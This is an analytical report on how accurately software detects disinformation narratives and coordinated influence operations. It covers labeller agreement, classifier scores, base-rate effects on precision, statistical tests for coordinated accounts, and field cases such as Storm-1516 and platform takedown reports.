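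People labelling Telegram messages also agreed less as the labels became more specific. For *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels*, three people labelled the same 103 messages. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.887 on whether a message contained any pro-Russian narrative, 0.719 on which of nine broad families it belonged to, and 0.626 on which narrative it was.

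Low agreement between labellers makes accuracy figures harder to interpret. Suppose the labels for a yes-or-no question are wrong 15 per cent of the time, at random. Software that never made a mistake would score only 85 per cent. Software that was right 90 per cent of the time would score 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78 per cent. The second term covers cases where the software and the label are both wrong and so agree. Someone who saw only the 78 per cent could not tell how much of the shortfall came from the software's errors. Small differences between systems also mean little, because another team's labels might reverse them.

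Labelling errors may be systematic. People who share a political outlook can agree closely on labels that others would dispute, and software that reproduces their judgements will then score well. Kappa cannot be used to detect this problem because it measures only how much the labellers agree with each other.

When the software disagrees with a label, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. In one of the diplomats' tweets, an EU official wrote that the Commission had been working on its coronavirus response, and that he or she had called Italy's prime minister to express support. The labellers assigned the tweet to a narrative of the EU as an "avant-garde political actor". *Zero-shot narrative detection* tried to classify it 160 times, using four models, eight kinds of prompt and five runs of each combination. Only one attempt matched the label. The paper attributes this to the tweet's subtlety,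 but the label may not fit the tweet well.

### What the classifiers score

The table shows that methods differed widely in how well they detected whether a Telegram message contained any narrative. It includes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no better than chance. All rows except the last use the 103 messages that all three people labelled.

| Method | F1 | MCC |
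|---|---:|---:|
| Similarity, three embedding models | 0.37 to 0.51 | −0.07 to 0.14 |
| Entailment model | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Four language models, no examples | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with examples | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| The same, on all 412 labelled messages | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The similarity and entailment methods barely worked. The final software found a narrative in 36 per cent of the 81,369 messages it processed. If the share in the test messages was similar, flagging every message would have given an F1 score of 0.53, about the same as the entailment model and better than any of the embedding models. *Graph-Based Detection* attributes the failure to implicit meaning, because a message can support a narrative without resembling its description, as the engineer's post does.

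Adding examples to the prompt raised Gemini's score from 0.76 to 0.85. Gemini alone outperformed every combination of language models. On the harder task of assigning messages to the nine families, its F1 score on all 412 messages was 0.76 (an average weighted by family size). The software also matches messages to 380 sub-narratives, but the published comparison does not cover that task.

Scores on the SemEval articles are lower. Each article can carry several narratives, and there are 21 narratives and 95 sub-narratives to choose from, counting the "other" categories.

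| System | Trained on the task's articles | F1, narratives | F1, sub-narratives |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Best competition entry, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 | Yes | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Article summaries, then yes-or-no questions to language models | No | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Several cooperating GPT-4o agents | No | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Majority vote of four open models | No | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The entry in second place apparently took each article's topic from its file name, a clue that would not exist outside the competition.

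The same language model can do well or badly depending on the software around it. In *Improving Narrative Classification and Explanation via Fine Tuned Language Models*, Tyagi, Bouri and Gupta (2025) tested GPT-4o alone on data from the same competition and got an F1 score of only 0.25 for narratives. When they trained BERT, a much smaller and older model, to shorten the list of candidate narratives before GPT-4o made the final choice, the score rose to 0.47. Almost all of the improvement came from articles about climate change, where the score rose from 0.23 to 0.60. On the war in Ukraine it rose only from 0.30 to 0.33. Tyagi and colleagues calculated these figures after the competition, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the table. Still, GPT-4o scored 0.25 in one arrangement and 0.51 in another without any training on the task, so a buyer can infer little about a monitoring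 product's accuracy from the model it uses.

### Lists that age, and opinions that end up on them

Even accurate software can only find the narratives on its list. The Telegram project began with a list of 26 narratives and 360 sub-narratives that VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, had collected in 2022 and 2023. The messages dated from December 2024 to February 2026. The people labelling them kept finding pro-Russian narratives that did not fit the list, and added 20 sub-narratives in six new categories. With the original list, the software would have missed or misclassified these messages.

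Some of the missing narratives may have been common. Two of the five most common narratives in the finished dataset are numbered above 26, which suggests they were among the additions. One of the two is that Russia improves life in the occupied territories.

A list also reflects the outlook of the people who write it. PolyNarrative's creators acknowledged that Western institutions feature heavily in their list because of their analysts' backgrounds, according to *From Repetition to Recognition*. Another of the five most common Telegram narratives is "Discrediting or ridiculing representatives of Ukrainian authorities", and software cannot tell from the text alone whether a post that fits it comes from a Russian propagandist or from a Ukrainian who thinks a minister is incompetent.

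Software that proposes its own narratives might avoid some of these problems. *From Repetition to Recognition* tested two kinds on seven datasets. Clustering methods group similar claims. Graph methods build a network of statements and the people, organisations and events they mention, and look for tightly connected parts. In both cases, a language model writes a one-sentence narrative for each group.

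The results depended heavily on how many similar claims the clustering method required to form a group. The default minimum was 25, and the method discarded claims that did not fit into a group. At this setting, it proposed 141 narratives on PolyNarrative, of which 83 per cent were about the war and only 2 per cent about climate change, the other main topic. With a minimum of 15, climate narratives made up 34 per cent of 332 proposals. With a minimum of two, the method proposed 4,069 narratives, too many for people to check. The automatic scores did not show that climate change was almost absent at the default setting.

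The graph methods kept both topics, but in the version that people checked, 38 per cent of the narratives proposed for PolyNarrative were based on a single claim. This is not necessarily a fault, since a new narrative may first appear as a single claim. The two people who checked the proposals recognised many of these as disinformation narratives, even though they could not see how often each one occurred in the data.

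The checkers, both members of the research team, agreed much less about which proposals were new. In one set of results from PolyNarrative, they marked 31 proposals between them as disinformation narratives outside the dataset's topics, but agreed on only nine.

Some of the proposals are ordinary political opinions. From 99 advertisements in a collection opposing climate action, the software derived the narrative "Market-driven energy production is superior to government regulation and restrictive environmental mandates". Both checkers accepted it as a disinformation narrative missing from the existing lists. Companies may well spread this message in organised campaigns, and it is reasonable to study those campaigns. But a monitoring system that used this label would flag anyone who argued for deregulation. The paper says that a larger panel including subject experts should review the proposals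 before anyone adds them to a taxonomy.

### Checking whether a claim is false

Published results suggest that software was already good at spotting false claims before large language models became common. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *[SoK] The Challenges of Machine Learning for Trust and Safety*, reviewed 248 papers from 2009 to 2023. About 70 per cent of the papers that gave performance figures reported an accuracy above 80 per cent on at least one task.

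Very few of these methods checked any facts. Most looked for signs that often accompany falsehood, such as emotional language, a disreputable source or an unusual pattern of sharing. Even among methods designed to judge individual claims, about 60 per cent used such signs. Methods that use them can work well on articles like those in the training data and fail on anything else.

Xiao and Mayer tested a neural network from 2021 that had been 99.5 per cent accurate on a collection of 45,000 news articles. All the true articles in its training data came from Reuters. The researchers collected 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*, then falsified half of each set by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, which left the style unchanged. The network was right about half the time on both sets, which is no better than chance.

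The review covers an earlier generation of software and leaves a fuller discussion of language models to later work. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 newer models on posts from Reddit forums about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. Two cancer specialists labelled 400 posts, and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. The specialists' agreement on whether a post contained misinformation (kappa 0.85) was far higher than for most narrative labels.

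GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest F1 score, at 0.896. GPT-4o, almost two years older, reached 0.891. For the full collection of posts, the researchers chose GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which cost less to run than GPT-5.5 and missed fewer posts with misinformation.

These F1 scores are averages over posts with and without misinformation, and they are higher than the precision of the flags. The published rates imply that, among 390 test posts, GPT-4o caught 153 of the 156 with misinformation but also flagged 40 of the other 234, a precision of 79 per cent. Gemini caught the same number and wrongly flagged 39. Requiring both models to agree hardly helped, since 37 of the 189 posts that both flagged were false positives.

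The researchers then ran the two models on 133,813 other posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 and Gemini flagged 3,680, but they agreed on only 1,730.

| | Test posts | Full collection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged by at least one model | 196 | 4,883 |
| Flagged by both | 189 | 1,730 |
| Share flagged by both | 96% | 35% |

The test posts were probably easier to classify than typical forum posts. Misinformation is rare in these forums, so the researchers used four other language models to find candidates. They gave the specialists 200 posts that those models agreed were misinformation and 200 that they agreed were not, which left out many borderline cases. Even so, the specialists found misinformation in only 161 of the 400 posts, so they disagreed with the models on at least 39 of the 200 flagged posts.

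In the full collection, 3,153 posts were flagged by one model but not the other. If a forum used such software, its choice between these two almost equally good models would determine whether the people who wrote those posts heard from a moderator.

Many of the flagged posts did not clearly endorse a false claim. In the 1,730 posts that both models flagged, the writer accepted the claim outright in 29 per cent of cases, leaned towards it but had questions in 20 per cent, and only asked about it in 32 per cent. These shares are rough, because a language model assigned them with an F1 score of just 0.67, and the specialists' own agreement on the writer's stance had a kappa of only 0.49. The models had been instructed to judge whether a post contained misinformation, not whether its writer believed it, so a patient asking whether a herbal cure works could get the same flag as the person selling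 it.

Cancer is also a relatively favourable subject for language models, since much of the medical evidence is older than their training data. Pessianzadeh and colleagues gave the models a definition of misinformation, instructions and at most five examples of each kind, and asked them to judge the text of each post. Good results under these conditions do not show how the models would handle a claim about an explosion the night before. A model has no information about such a recent event unless it can search the web, and in the first hours the search results it relies on may mostly repeat the rumour.

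Web search cannot settle every claim, either. Only the engineer and her gas supplier can check whether her bill really doubled.

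## Why rare targets and coincidence produce false alarms

The two language models in the cancer study agreed far less often where misinformation was rare. Rarity also lowers precision, even if the software's error rates stay the same.

### A million accounts

Suppose 1,000,000 accounts take part in a conversation and 1,000 of them belong to an influence operation. A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate would flag 900 of the operation's accounts and 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags would be correct, a precision of about 8 per cent.

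The same calculation works for any base rate. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Correct flags then make up r × b of all accounts and wrong flags make up f × (1 − b), so:

precision = r·b ÷ (r·b + f·(1 − b))

To reach 90 per cent precision with the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only 100 people alongside its 900 correct flags. Its false positive rate would have to fall to 100 in 999,000, or about 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the original rate. Better recall would hardly raise precision. A detector that found all 1,000 operation accounts but still flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would have a precision of 9 per cent.

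Stefan Axelsson warned engineers who build software to detect network break-ins about this problem in a paper published in 2000. Erbacher reported in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around 1 per cent, and that the rare exception reached 0.1 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent would raise precision in the example to 47 per cent.

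Real operations can be this rare. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, collected tweets on four topics and added tweets from operations that Twitter had exposed. The table shows the share of accounts that belonged to the operations and the precision a detector with 90 per cent recall would have at that share.

| Conversation | Operation accounts | Precision, 1% false positive rate | Precision, 0.1% false positive rate |
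|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evenly balanced test set | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Xinjiang, 2021 | 0.30% | 21% | 73% |
| Hong Kong, 2020 | 0.21% | 16% | 65% |
| Black Lives Matter, 2016 | 0.17% | 13% | 61% |
| US presidential debates, 2020 | 0.05% | 5% | 32% |

Smith and colleagues chose topics on which Twitter had already found operations, so the share in an ordinary conversation is probably lower.

Some benchmarks are closer to the top row. After Silva and colleagues removed inactive accounts, their Venezuelan dataset contained 475 operation accounts and 104 controls. Software that flagged every account would have had a precision of 82 per cent. AUC is no guide to precision either, because it does not depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates and weighing it against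 the consequences of acting on a flag.

A precision of 8 per cent can be good enough if a flag only prompts an analyst to look at the account. The flagged accounts are about 83 times as likely to belong to the operation as accounts picked at random, and the analyst has 10,890 to examine instead of a million. At five minutes each, reviewing them would still take about 900 hours. A platform that suspended flagged accounts automatically would suspend eleven genuine users for every operation account.

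### What a second check adds

Suppose the analyst runs another detector on the 10,890 flagged accounts and keeps only those it also flags. If this detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, the analyst keeps 810 of the 900 operation accounts and about 100 of the 9,990 genuine ones. Precision rises from 8 to 89 per cent, but the analyst misses 90 more operation accounts.

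Detectors that use the same signal don't make independent mistakes. If both look at timing, football fans who all post at the final whistle will fool both. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, on tests for an infection in sheep, gives formulas for combining tests whose results depend on each other. For two detectors with the same recall r and false positive rate f, and a correlation of c between their results, they become:

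combined recall = r² + c·r(1 − r)

combined false positive rate = f² + c·f(1 − f)

| Correlation | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 819 | 1,089 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 833 | 2,572 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 5,045 | 14% |
| 1 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than halves the precision, and correlations in practice can be much higher. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. Among those without cancer, the correlation between the two results was 0.48.

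Using language models from different companies does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same task as an entailment model. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·c) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. By the same measure, human annotators provided the equivalent of 5.8 independent votes. A human reviewer may therefore add more than another model would, unless the reviewer sees the software's verdict first and defers to it.

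Combining different kinds of evidence works better. Smith and colleagues paired account traits, such as a missing profile description or an unusual posting app, with the hashtags that accounts with those traits favoured. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as it goes from flagging only the accounts it scores highest to flagging enough to catch the whole operation. Random guessing would score no more than the base rate.

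| Conversation | Account traits only | Hashtags only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Xinjiang | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Hong Kong | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| US presidential debates | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.006 | 0.083 | 0.13 |

The Xinjiang result shows that software can find a rare operation with few false alarms if the operation's accounts are distinctive enough. For the Russian operation on Black Lives Matter, the method did far better than guessing, but most of its flags would still have been wrong. The groupings also varied from run to run, so Smith and colleagues averaged 20 to 40 runs for each topic.

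### Coincidences among millions of pairs

Software that compares accounts with each other has many more chances to be wrong, because 10,000 accounts form 49,995,000 pairs. Even if only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs is similar enough by chance to be linked, the software will wrongly link about 5,000 pairs.

A long list of coincidences can mislead in the same way. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that monitors 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵, but a system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 would flag about 226 of a million innocent people.

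People with more exposure to monitoring match more indicators by chance. In another of Pollanen's examples, a system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 indicators. Residents of one neighbourhood have a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each indicator, and residents of another have a 2 per cent chance. The second neighbourhood gets about 23 times as many false alerts, although its residents are only four times as likely to match each indicator. People who post a lot on social media, including activists and journalists, are in a similar position.

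Pollanen argues that beyond a certain scale, adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure. This claim seems too strong for a system of fixed size. In the first example, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 matches would cut the expected false alerts from 226 to fewer than one. But the system would then miss more real targets, and false alerts would return as it added indicators. Pollanen did not test the model on a real surveillance system.

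In the Cuban data that Silva and colleagues studied, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but one pair used hashtags more often. A score that high would occur by chance more than 90 per cent of the time for that pair, but less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair.

The time window also affects how many coincidences the software picks up. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 operations. Short windows found tightly synchronised groups but could miss slower ones. Long windows could also link people who had independently shared the same popular post. Overlapping the windows made little difference.

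Researchers can estimate how much apparent coordination arises by chance by looking at control accounts. Wang and colleagues had reported evidence of cooperation between states, but it disappeared when Pantè and colleagues did this. Researchers can also use a null model, which describes how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues use null models to test every pair of accounts that acted on the same hashtag, link or post. For each shared item, the software measures the average wait between one account's action and the other's next action. It then randomly redraws the timestamps 100 times and counts how many redraws give an average wait at least as short as the real one. If 4 do, the p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.05. Fisher's method then combines the p-values for all the items a pair shares. Two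 items with p-values of 0.05 give a combined value of 0.017.

The result depends on what the null model preserves when it redraws the posting times. Suppose the forty members of the Lyon union branch use the same hashtag in their six o'clock posts.

| Null model | What it preserves | How the union's posts would look |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform by type of action | The period in which anyone took that type of action | Very suspicious |
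| Uniform by account | The period in which each account was active | Very suspicious |
| Account activity | The date of each action and each account's usual hours | Less suspicious if members usually post in the evening |
| Item virality | The times at which all accounts used the item | Hardly suspicious if few other people used the hashtag |

The item virality model accounts for people reacting to the same news at the same moment. But if an operation's accounts are almost the only ones using a hashtag, their own burst of posts sets the model's baseline for normal timing. If only two accounts used an item, once each, the p-value is always 1.

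### How small a group can be found

Iannucci and colleagues turn each p-value into a score, −ln(p) − 1. Pairs synchronised only by chance score 0 on average, and a p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 2.0. The signal strength of a group, μ, is the average score of all its pairs, counting pairs that never acted on the same item as 0.

Finding the group then resembles a known problem in statistics, that of finding a small block of raised numbers in a large table of random ones. For a group of k accounts hidden among n, there are two boundaries:

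μ₁ = the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) ÷ (k − 1)) and √2·n ÷ k²

μ₂ = the smaller of √n ÷ (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1))

These separate three regimes:

- **Impossible (μ below μ₁).** No method can reliably tell whether there is a group at all. The probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing a real group add up to at least 0.34, however much computing power the analyst has.
- **Hard (μ from μ₁ up to μ₂).** An exhaustive search of every possible group might succeed, but 10,000 accounts contain about 10¹³⁵ different groups of 50. The two fast tests that Iannucci and colleagues consider do not work here.
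- **Easy (μ at or above μ₂).** At least one of the fast tests works. One adds up all the scores in the table. The other computes the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that rises when the table contains a strong enough block of high scores.

For 50 accounts among 10,000, μ₁ is √(2 ln 200 ÷ 49) = 0.47 and μ₂ is √10,000 ÷ 49 = 2.04. For 200 accounts, μ₁ is √(2 ln 50 ÷ 199) = 0.20 and μ₂ is √(2 × 10,000 × 9,999) ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.36.

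| | 50 accounts | 200 accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs in the group | 1,225 | 19,900 |
| Impossible below | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Easy from | 2.04 | 0.36 |
| Typical p-value of a pair where "easy" begins | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The last row converts the signal strength back into a p-value (the geometric mean), which is 0.37 for unrelated accounts. A group of 200 can be easy to detect even if each pair looks almost ordinary, because so many pairs are slightly too close. A group of 50 has to be much more conspicuous to be detected. The operator can weaken the signal by having the accounts push different posts and hashtags, because pairs with nothing in common count as 0.

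An analyst can make a group easier to detect by searching a smaller population. Among 1,000 accounts, a group of 50 becomes easy to detect at a score of 0.58, provided that all 50 are still among them. Among a million accounts, the threshold for easy detection rises to 20.4, above the maximum of 20 that Iannucci and colleagues allow for any pair's score.

"Easy" means only that a fast test can detect that a group exists. For the group of 200, adding up the scores works once the signal reaches 0.36, but the total does not show which accounts are members. The eigenvalue test can also point to particular accounts, but only once the signal reaches 0.50.

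The theory makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There is one group, its size is known, and all its pairs are equally synchronised.
- Every pair has shared at least one item, so that the software can test it.
- The p-values of different pairs are independent.

None of these assumptions holds in real data. For example, an operation may have several teams, and one account's odd posting habits affect every pair that includes it.

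### Dense groups that are not the operation

Iannucci and colleagues then applied the method to the 26 Twitter operations from the earlier benchmark. They built 199 networks, covering seven types of action and a pooled version for each operation. The table shows how many networks were easy according to the theory. It also shows how often a search run without being given the operation's size found a group more tightly linked than chance would explain, and how often the group the search returned contained significantly more operation accounts than a random selection would.

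| Null model | Classed as easy | Unusually dense group found | Group matched the operation better than chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform by type of action | 168 | 181 | 127 |
| Uniform by account | 162 | 192 | 143 |
| Account activity | 107 | 190 | 112 |
| Item virality | 72 | 184 | 84 |

The choice of null model changed the conclusion for most networks. Among networks that covered a single type of action, all four models gave the same regime in only 22 per cent of cases. The choice can also determine whether the union branch's members look like a campaign or like people who post after work.

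The search found an unusually dense group in more than 90 per cent of networks under every null model. With the account activity model, it found such a group in 47 of the 51 networks where detecting the operation should have been impossible, and the median F1 score of the groups it returned there was 0.00. A statistically significant cluster therefore shows only that some accounts act together more than the null model allows for. They may be fans, campaigners or people following the same news rather than part of an influence operation. None of the four models accounts for both people's daily habits and the popularity of an item.

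The regimes helped to predict failure. In the hard and impossible networks, the eigenvalue method had a median F1 of at most 0.04, compared with 0.35 to 0.66 in the easy ones. But Iannucci and colleagues used the labels to measure each operation's signal. An analyst looking for an unknown operation has no such labels, and can only calculate how strong the signal would have to be for a group of a given size.

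Every operation that was easy to detect in the network pooling all seven types of action was already easy to detect in at least one of the separate networks. Adding the scores would divide both boundaries by √7, or about 2.6, if a group coordinated equally strongly in all seven types and the evidence from each were independent. But pairs had shared items in only 1.34 types on average, and different parts of an operation used different types.

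The eigenvalue method picked a group of mostly ordinary users from the pooled networks. The group's signal was 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as the operation's, so these users looked more coordinated than the accounts the software was meant to find. Pooling also added no new kind of evidence, since all seven networks measure timing. Smith and colleagues got much better results by combining signals that included account traits.

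The two uniform null models, the crudest of the four, had the best recovery scores even though they made ordinary control accounts look synchronised in almost every network. Iannucci and colleagues point to a possible bias in which operations Twitter caught and to the controls' short records. According to *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025), the collection contains about 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts, or about 43 each. Under the uniform-by-account model, two posts a minute apart look far more unusual for operation accounts than for controls, because the model spreads each account's posts over the whole period it was active. Operations whose accounts keep ordinary hours could be harder to find than these results suggest.

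## What systems in use have caught, and what they report about their errors

Monitors working on live platforms have no list of the accounts or posts that the software should find, as they would in a benchmark test. The strongest field evidence therefore comes from a campaign that researchers already knew about and could follow from the day each false story appeared.

### Eleven invented purchases

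Between July 2023 and December 2024, a pro-Russian operation called Storm-1516 released eleven fabricated stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries, including yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, measured each story's share of the conversation on X about the couple.

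The researchers chose distinctive words for each story, such as "Bugatti" or "Cartier". They used a commercial monitoring tool to count the posts that contained both those words and the couple's name, then divided this by the number of all posts with the name. They calculated this share for each week from four weeks before a story's release to four weeks after. To estimate the effect in a given week, they subtracted the average share in the four weeks before release from that week's share, then averaged the results over the eleven stories.

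People posted about the couple roughly 525,000 times in an average week. If 40,000 of those posts also mentioned a Bugatti, the share would be 7.6 per cent, about the rise the study found in the week of release. Linvill rounds the figure to 8 per cent in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

| Share of posts or searches about the couple | Four weeks before | Change in release week | Change one week later |
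|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X posts with the story's distinctive words | Under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points |
| X posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | No clear change |
| Google searches with the story's words | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points |

False positives are low because hardly anyone had written "Cartier" and "Zelenska" in the same post before the story came out. The four earlier weeks serve as a control, like the control accounts in other studies, because any matches in those weeks are unrelated to the story. If the background rate stayed below 0.1 per cent, at most about one match in 75 during the release week was a coincidence.

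As with any keyword search, some matches may come from people disputing the story. Fact-checks of corruption claims made up about 0.3 per cent of all posts about the couple, compared with the 10 per cent that implied corruption. The eleven stories averaged only about 1.5 per cent of posts over the whole period, so if every fact-check had concerned one of them, about a fifth of the matches could have been rebuttals.

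The method can't follow a narrative made of ordinary words, such as "Zelenskyy is corrupt" or "sanctions only hurt Europe", because these contain no distinctive term like "Cartier". It also misses people who write "his new sports car", and it can't detect a story that nobody has identified yet, because the researchers need the words and the release date first.

To measure talk of corruption in general, Warren and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, label a random sample of 40,000 posts. They compared its labels with those of two people on 299 posts. Its precision for posts implying corruption was 87 per cent, but its recall was 58 per cent, mostly because it lacked images, earlier posts in a thread and that week's news. The true level of such talk may therefore be higher than 10 per cent. The rise after each release is more reliable, provided the model was no better at recognising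 Storm-1516's stories than other accusations.

The study also assumes that no other event caused the rises. This is much more plausible for eleven stories released in different weeks, all followed by an increase, than it would be for one. Fake accounts could have inflated the counts, so the researchers repeated the analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers. The effects stayed the same or grew.

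None of this shows that anyone changed their mind. Earlier studies of Russian operations found no effect on attitudes or votes. Warren and colleagues argue that such operations can succeed just by changing what people talk about, since politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion. They have evidence that the conversation changed, but they did not test whether politicians responded to it.

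Software that looks for coordinated accounts would probably have found little of this campaign. Viginum analysed 77 Storm-1516 stories and, according to Warren and colleagues, found that paid influencers with large followings did most of the spreading, with no widespread use of bot networks. Journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University first brought the campaign to wide attention. NewsGuard, a company that keeps a database of false claims about the war, also follows it. Its report *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) says that Russian influence operations, especially Storm-1516, overtook Russia's official media as a source of such claims in 2025. The count includes only claims that NewsGuard's analysts found and judged false, so it depends partly on where they looked.

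### A bot farm and ninety posts

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X said that 200 of them were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy", according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. Those 200 accounts complained that data centres were straining the grid and raising household bills.

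X did not say what first made it suspicious, who ran the accounts or how it connected them to China. Renée DiResta, a former researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X also did not explicitly say it had removed the accounts. She asks what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, since the 200 could have been a dedicated campaign or a sideline of a large spam business.

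Linvill could check part of the claim because Clemson keeps data from suspended accounts. He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had received any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

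The monitoring seems to have worked very well on these accounts, since X stopped them before they found an audience. The announcement seven months later gave a different impression, and had 3.2 million views by the time The Next Web wrote about it.

In June, OpenAI had described what Linvill believes is the same operation. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) reports that people writing in Simplified Chinese had asked ChatGPT for English comments and comic strips about electricity prices, posing as Americans. They also uploaded work reports on how to build believable Facebook personas and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded from this that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. It published screenshots and hashtags but did not say what had first drawn its attention to the accounts, and outsiders can't examine the chat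 logs. The accompanying summary, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), reports no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

A narrative classifier would have been the wrong tool here. The fake accounts linked to genuine news stories, and X did not call their claims false. A University of Pennsylvania survey in August found that 61 per cent of respondents opposed new data centres in their area. Software that flagged posts blaming data centres for higher bills would have flagged vast numbers of real people for every fake account. There is also a conflict of interest. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company with a stake in building them.

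In October X announced that it had suspended another 13,000 accounts, which it linked to Iran, China and Russia. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that X found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations" but gave no figures for each country. Even large totals look small beside the volume of ordinary spam. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told British MPs it had suspended 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024, which is 4,000 times the size of the bot farm.

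### What starts an investigation

When companies and agencies explain how a case began, they often credit a person or another organisation, though a reader of their announcements could think that software found the whole network by itself.

| Detection | What first raised suspicion | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516, Viginum's 2025 report | Journalists and academics had already exposed it | An analysis of 77 stories |
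| Matriochka, Viginum's 2024 report | Work by a Russian collective and two non-governmental organisations | A report on the operation |
| Network tied to Storm-2035, Meta, early 2025 | Information from Google's threat analysts | A case summary |
| Romanian network, Meta, early 2025 | Meta's own investigation of the region | A case summary |
| Data Center Bandwagon, OpenAI, June 2026 | Not stated | Screenshots, hashtags and a description of the prompts |
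| Bot farm, X, August 2026 | Not stated | Two totals and some screenshots |
| YouTube channels, Google, spring 2026 | Not stated | The number of channels, their language and their political line |

The two early Meta cases come from Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). The first involved Storm-2035, an operation that OpenAI and Microsoft had exposed the previous August, so it shows one company's discovery leading to another's. Meta removed both networks before they built a genuine audience.

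Once investigators have a few accounts, software can help find the rest. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a fraud case in which a partner organisation supplied some suspicious advertising accounts, and Meta traced them to a network of more than 10,000 Facebook accounts, pages and other assets aimed at older Americans. The company also uses automated and manual searches to catch influence networks that try to return after a removal. Finding more of a known network is much easier than the task in the benchmarks, because investigators start with accounts they already distrust and have login and device data that outside researchers never see.

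The 2026 report says that Meta has removed hundreds of influence networks since it began publishing these cases, including 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. The report describes new campaigns by the Russian groups behind Doppelganger, which Meta first reported in 2022, and nine other operations from Russia, France, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Meta publishes technical indicators from these cases on the software-sharing site GitHub, and other companies can use them to search their own services.

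Google publishes far less about each case. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) has more than 90 entries for April and May, most of them two sentences long. One reports the removal of 5,090 YouTube channels linked to China. Another covers 157 channels linked to the United States that supported one American party and criticised another. Three entries credit outside leads, two from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and one from Meta, and all three concern websites that Google blocked from its news services. Readers can't tell from the other entries whether software, a complaint or an analyst first identified the activity. They also can't judge whether Google was right, which matters more when the channels promote a domestic party.

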